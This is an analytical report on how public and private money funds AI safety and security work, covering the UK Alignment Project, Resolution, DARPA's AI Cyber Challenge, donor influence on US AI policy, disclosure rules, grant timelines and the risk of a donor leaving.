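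### The Alignment Project

The best-documented joint fund is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million for alignment research. By February 2026 new backers had added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The total of £27 million went to 60 projects in eight countries.

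The backers are governments, companies and charities. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from DSIT, the ministry that houses UK AISI, lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences, two British public research funders and an Australian government institute. UK AISI has not broken down the £27 million total by backer, so it is unclear how much came from taxpayers.

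OpenAI's share probably added to the fund, at least in the first round. UK AISI had already shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applicants for full proposals. At the average grant of about £450,000, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and OpenAI's £5.6 million paid for about 12 more from the shortlist. But without the private money, public money might have funded a second round, and only the ministry's earlier budget plans could show whether it later held anything back.

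#### Who chooses the projects

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage application process. Applicants first send a short outline, which the institute judges on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Those who pass spend about four weeks improving their proposal with an assigned expert, called a "Research Sponsor". A panel that excludes the assigned sponsors makes the final assessment, so nobody judges a proposal they helped to improve.

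OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence this process and only increases the number of vetted projects that can go ahead. The timing supports this claim, because OpenAI announced its gift when the expert reviews were already well advanced. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit and one of the backers, helps to administer the grant.

However, the claim covers only OpenAI. The guidance lets every funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions, and Anthropic and Amazon were members from the start. UK AISI's *How to apply* also says that other funders may set their own terms for the grants. None of this shows that a company blocked a project, but a rejected applicant who had criticised Anthropic could not tell whether the panel or a funder had marked the proposal down. UK AISI could resolve this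 by publishing which funders gave scores and whether any score changed a decision.

A company can also influence research by choosing which fund to support. The Alignment Project accepts work on two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Neither concerns the theft of model weights, so a hardware security team would fit no better here than in Open Philanthropy's technical call.

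UK AISI's own Challenge Fund is closer to security, offering £50,000 to £200,000 for work on subjects such as cyberattacks and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. In *Grants*, UK AISI asks applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The rule is meant to prevent crowding out in the other direction, where public money replaces private or university money. Applicants have a reason to say that their project meets the rule, and UK AISI can hardly check whether it does.

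#### The second round

In February 2026 DSIT said a second round of the Alignment Project was due to open that summer. By mid-August UK AISI had stated on the project's page that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason on the page.

By then, several people behind the project were starting a private organisation, Resolution. Resolution says its founders include Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, and two others from the team that ran the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving awarded it $160 million (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift, that is more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding.

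The evidence doesn't show whether private money replaced public money here. The government might have dropped the second round because the team was leaving, because the budget was tight, or because it preferred another kind of grant. Coefficient Giving filled a gap if officials had already decided to stop, but replaced public funding if they stopped because they knew a donor would pay. The two organisations also do different jobs, since Resolution will mostly employ its own researchers and has only a small budget for grants to others. A university mathematician who hoped to apply in the summer of 2026 had no equivalent fund to turn to.

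### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge combined public prizes with gifts from AI companies. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams built "cyber reasoning systems", programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest competition so far for such systems. It used real open-source software of the kind that hospitals and power companies depend on, whereas DARPA's earlier contest, held from 2014 to 2016, used simplified programs on an artificial computer design.

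Seven teams reached the final and received $2 million each, according to DARPA (2024). The final offered another $8.5 million, with $4 million for the winner, $3 million for second place and $1.5 million for third. CyberScoop reports a further $1.4 million for teams that could show their systems working in critical infrastructure.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in model credits ($50,000 per team) and technical help, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. The credits totalled $1.05 million, about a twentieth of the $22.5 million in prizes for the two rounds. DARPA could have afforded to buy that much access itself, so the credits may partly have saved public money. The companies' cooperation was worth more than the credits themselves, because approved commercial models were almost the only outside service the systems could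 reach during a round. The competition also showed off those models to thousands of security specialists.

#### What the systems found

The organisers planted 70 flaws in software with 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the seven systems together found 54 of them (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), taking an average of 45 minutes per repair. DARPA later gave the rates as 86% and 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal. These later rates match 54 and 43 flaws out of 63, so DARPA may have removed seven planted flaws from the count.

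The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java. They produced repairs for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones, which is a weakness because much server software is written in C. The maintainers of one C program found and fixed a flaw at about the same time as the system found it, which at least suggests that the system was searching the right part of the code.

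DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task and compared it with bug bounties, which can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the systems look cheaper than they were, because a "task" could mean demonstrating that a flaw was real, repairing it, judging another tool's warning, or a combination of these, and several teams could succeed at the same task. The final round cost $359,000 in computing and model use across all seven teams, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team repaired. A single team would have spent much less, but neither the $152 nor the $8,300 includes the two years of work it took to build the systems.

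#### What happened to the tools

DARPA required the finalists in its competition to publish their code and offered them help with turning it into products, according to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025). All seven teams published their code, but *OSS-CRS*, by Chin, Kim and colleagues, found that the systems remained "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each had been built to run on the competition's cloud computers, which DARPA's organisers had since shut down, so a small software project could download the winning system for free but might be unable to start it.

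Chin and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech and one at Microsoft, wrote a framework that lets people run the systems on their own machines and combine parts from different ones. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry-backed body within the Linux Foundation, took in the framework in April 2026 (Diecks 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). OpenSSF says it now also hosts a second tool from the competition and has set up a group to continue the work.

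This is the clearest case of private bodies filling a gap left by a public programme. The order of events is documented. DARPA paid for the inventions, the computers they ran on became unavailable, and an industry body then gave the inventions a new home. The government paid for the start and left the upkeep to others, the reverse of what happened with Carnegie's libraries. Once a team has won its prize money, it has little reason to spend months making its code easy for strangers to install. DARPA could have withheld part of each prize until an outsider had run the system on an ordinary computer.

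### Donors and policy in Washington

A donor can also influence a government by paying people who advise it or work in it. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technical specialists in government. In December he reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and that RAND had played a key role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI.

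That order required developers of the largest models to tell the government who held the model weights and how they were protecting them. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The dispute is over what the money achieved, as the payments and placements are not seriously contested. Politico's account of RAND's role drew on a recording of an internal meeting. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing officials' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also suspected that strict rules for advanced models would benefit the leading developers. They had grounds for concern because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

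Horizon denied that it used its fellows to promote a policy agenda. Open Philanthropy defended its support for independent experts, and RAND defended its work as analysis that served the government's needs.

Both sides can be right about the facts. A donor that can choose researchers who already agree with it doesn't need to tell them what to conclude. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House before he joined RAND in 2022, so officials might well have called him without any grant from Open Philanthropy. But $15 million pays for a large team with detailed proposals ready when officials have only a few months to write an order. Groups worried about discrimination had fewer people with such proposals ready. Proving that the grant changed the order would require something like an early draft without the reporting rules and a record of who added them.

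AI companies have used the same route. Politico also reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A rule aimed only at foundations would therefore not cover these companies, which have the most direct interest in weak regulation.

#### What has to be disclosed

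US rules require disclosure of some private funding for government staff. When somebody outside the government pays a person to work in a Senate office for more than four weeks, the Senate's standing rules require the supervisor to report the source and amount to the ethics committee. If the source is a non-profit such as Horizon, its name might not reveal who funds it. Federal agencies can also borrow staff from some non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The non-profit can keep paying them, but they must obey federal conflict-of-interest law during the assignment.

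Think tanks have more freedom over what they disclose about their funding. A US charity reports its large donors to the tax authorities, but the public version of the form normally leaves out their names. The US House of Representatives requires outside witnesses to disclose related money from the federal government and foreign governments, but this would not cover a grant from an American foundation. RAND has chosen to disclose more since 2024, and other think tanks don't have to do the same.

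A useful rule would require disclosure of the original donor as well as the last organisation to handle the money, and of any large stake the donor holds in an AI company. With that information, a senator could invite advice from someone who disagreed.

### How fast each can act

Private money has a reputation for being faster than public money, and the largest recent example supports it. Resolution went from a first conversation with Coefficient Giving to a confirmed grant of $160 million in six weeks. A public body would struggle to award that much to a new organisation without a competition.

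The gap is much smaller for ordinary grants:

| Funder | Planned or reported time to a decision |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, for Resolution | 6 weeks from first conversation |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 technical call | About 2 months |
| Astralis Foundation | 8 weeks at most |
| UK AISI's Challenge Fund | Roughly 8 to 10 weeks |
| The Alignment Project | 8 to 10 weeks planned; results announced after 23 |
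| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 6 to 8 months |

The Astralis figure comes from Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a $10 million call for policy work. UK AISI's planned timetable is about as fast as those of these private funders and much faster than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. However, the Alignment Project planned its decisions for November 2025 and announced the winners on 20 February 2026, though it may have told them earlier. It had scheduled one week to sort the first-stage applications and received more than 800.

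The timing of payment can matter as much as the decision to fund. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A team with a one-year grant of £600,000 therefore has to cover about £50,000 in salaries and bills each month before it is reimbursed. A university can do that easily, but a start-up with three engineers may not be able to.

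### Who answers for a bad grant

Applicants to the Alignment Project can read its criteria in advance, and if it wastes money, members of Parliament can question the minister and public auditors can examine the accounts. These checks partly explain the milestone reports and late payments, because an official who has to justify a failed grant will want evidence that someone monitored it.

They did not produce an explanation for the missing second round. They are weaker in a joint fund because the minister can answer for the government's share, but Parliament has no power over how Schmidt Sciences or Anthropic scored an application.

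Private donors are accountable mainly to a board, if they have one, and under charity law. American private foundations have to list their grants in public tax returns, but a rich person who gives directly does not. This freedom lets donors support work that would embarrass a minister. Resolution chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because its founders might need to "yell" if they found that alignment was harder than the companies hoped. A government laboratory could also find it difficult to speak out if its ministers were courting those companies for investment.

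Public and private funders don't always make independent judgements. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit Redwood Research, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Shlegeris is well qualified, and most experts on the subject have taken money from one of the same few donors. A government that wants an independent opinion on those donors' priorities may therefore have to look for advisers in other fields, such as conventional computer security.

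### When the donor leaves

Private funders can disappear quickly. The Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, supported AI safety and other work on catastrophic risks. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's whole team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Some organisations had to consider whether to return money they had already received, because it might belong to FTX's customers.

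Most donors leave less abruptly, but a recipient can still run out of money before it replaces them. Suppose a security research group spends $3 million a year, gets 80% of it from one donor and has $1.5 million in reserve. If the donor leaves, the group loses $200,000 a month, and its reserve covers the gap for seven and a half months. That is enough time for at most one Survival and Flourishing Fund grant round, and the group's best engineers would probably start looking for other jobs well before the fund announced its decision.

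Resolution is similarly dependent at first, since Coefficient Giving is its only funder. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. It plans to raise money from a wider range of sources once it has results to show.

Those sources may all weaken at once. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, The Next Web reports. Much of that money would rise and fall with the companies' value. If thieves stole a frontier model and the share prices fell, donors would have less to give just when demand for better security was greatest. Tax revenue depends far less on these two companies, which is a good reason for governments to pay for work that has to continue for ten years.

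Governments also stop funding projects. The AI Cyber Challenge ended on schedule, but its tools still needed rescuing. Any funder could set aside a small part of each grant for the handover, to be spent in the last six months on instructions, spare computing capacity and finding the next owner.
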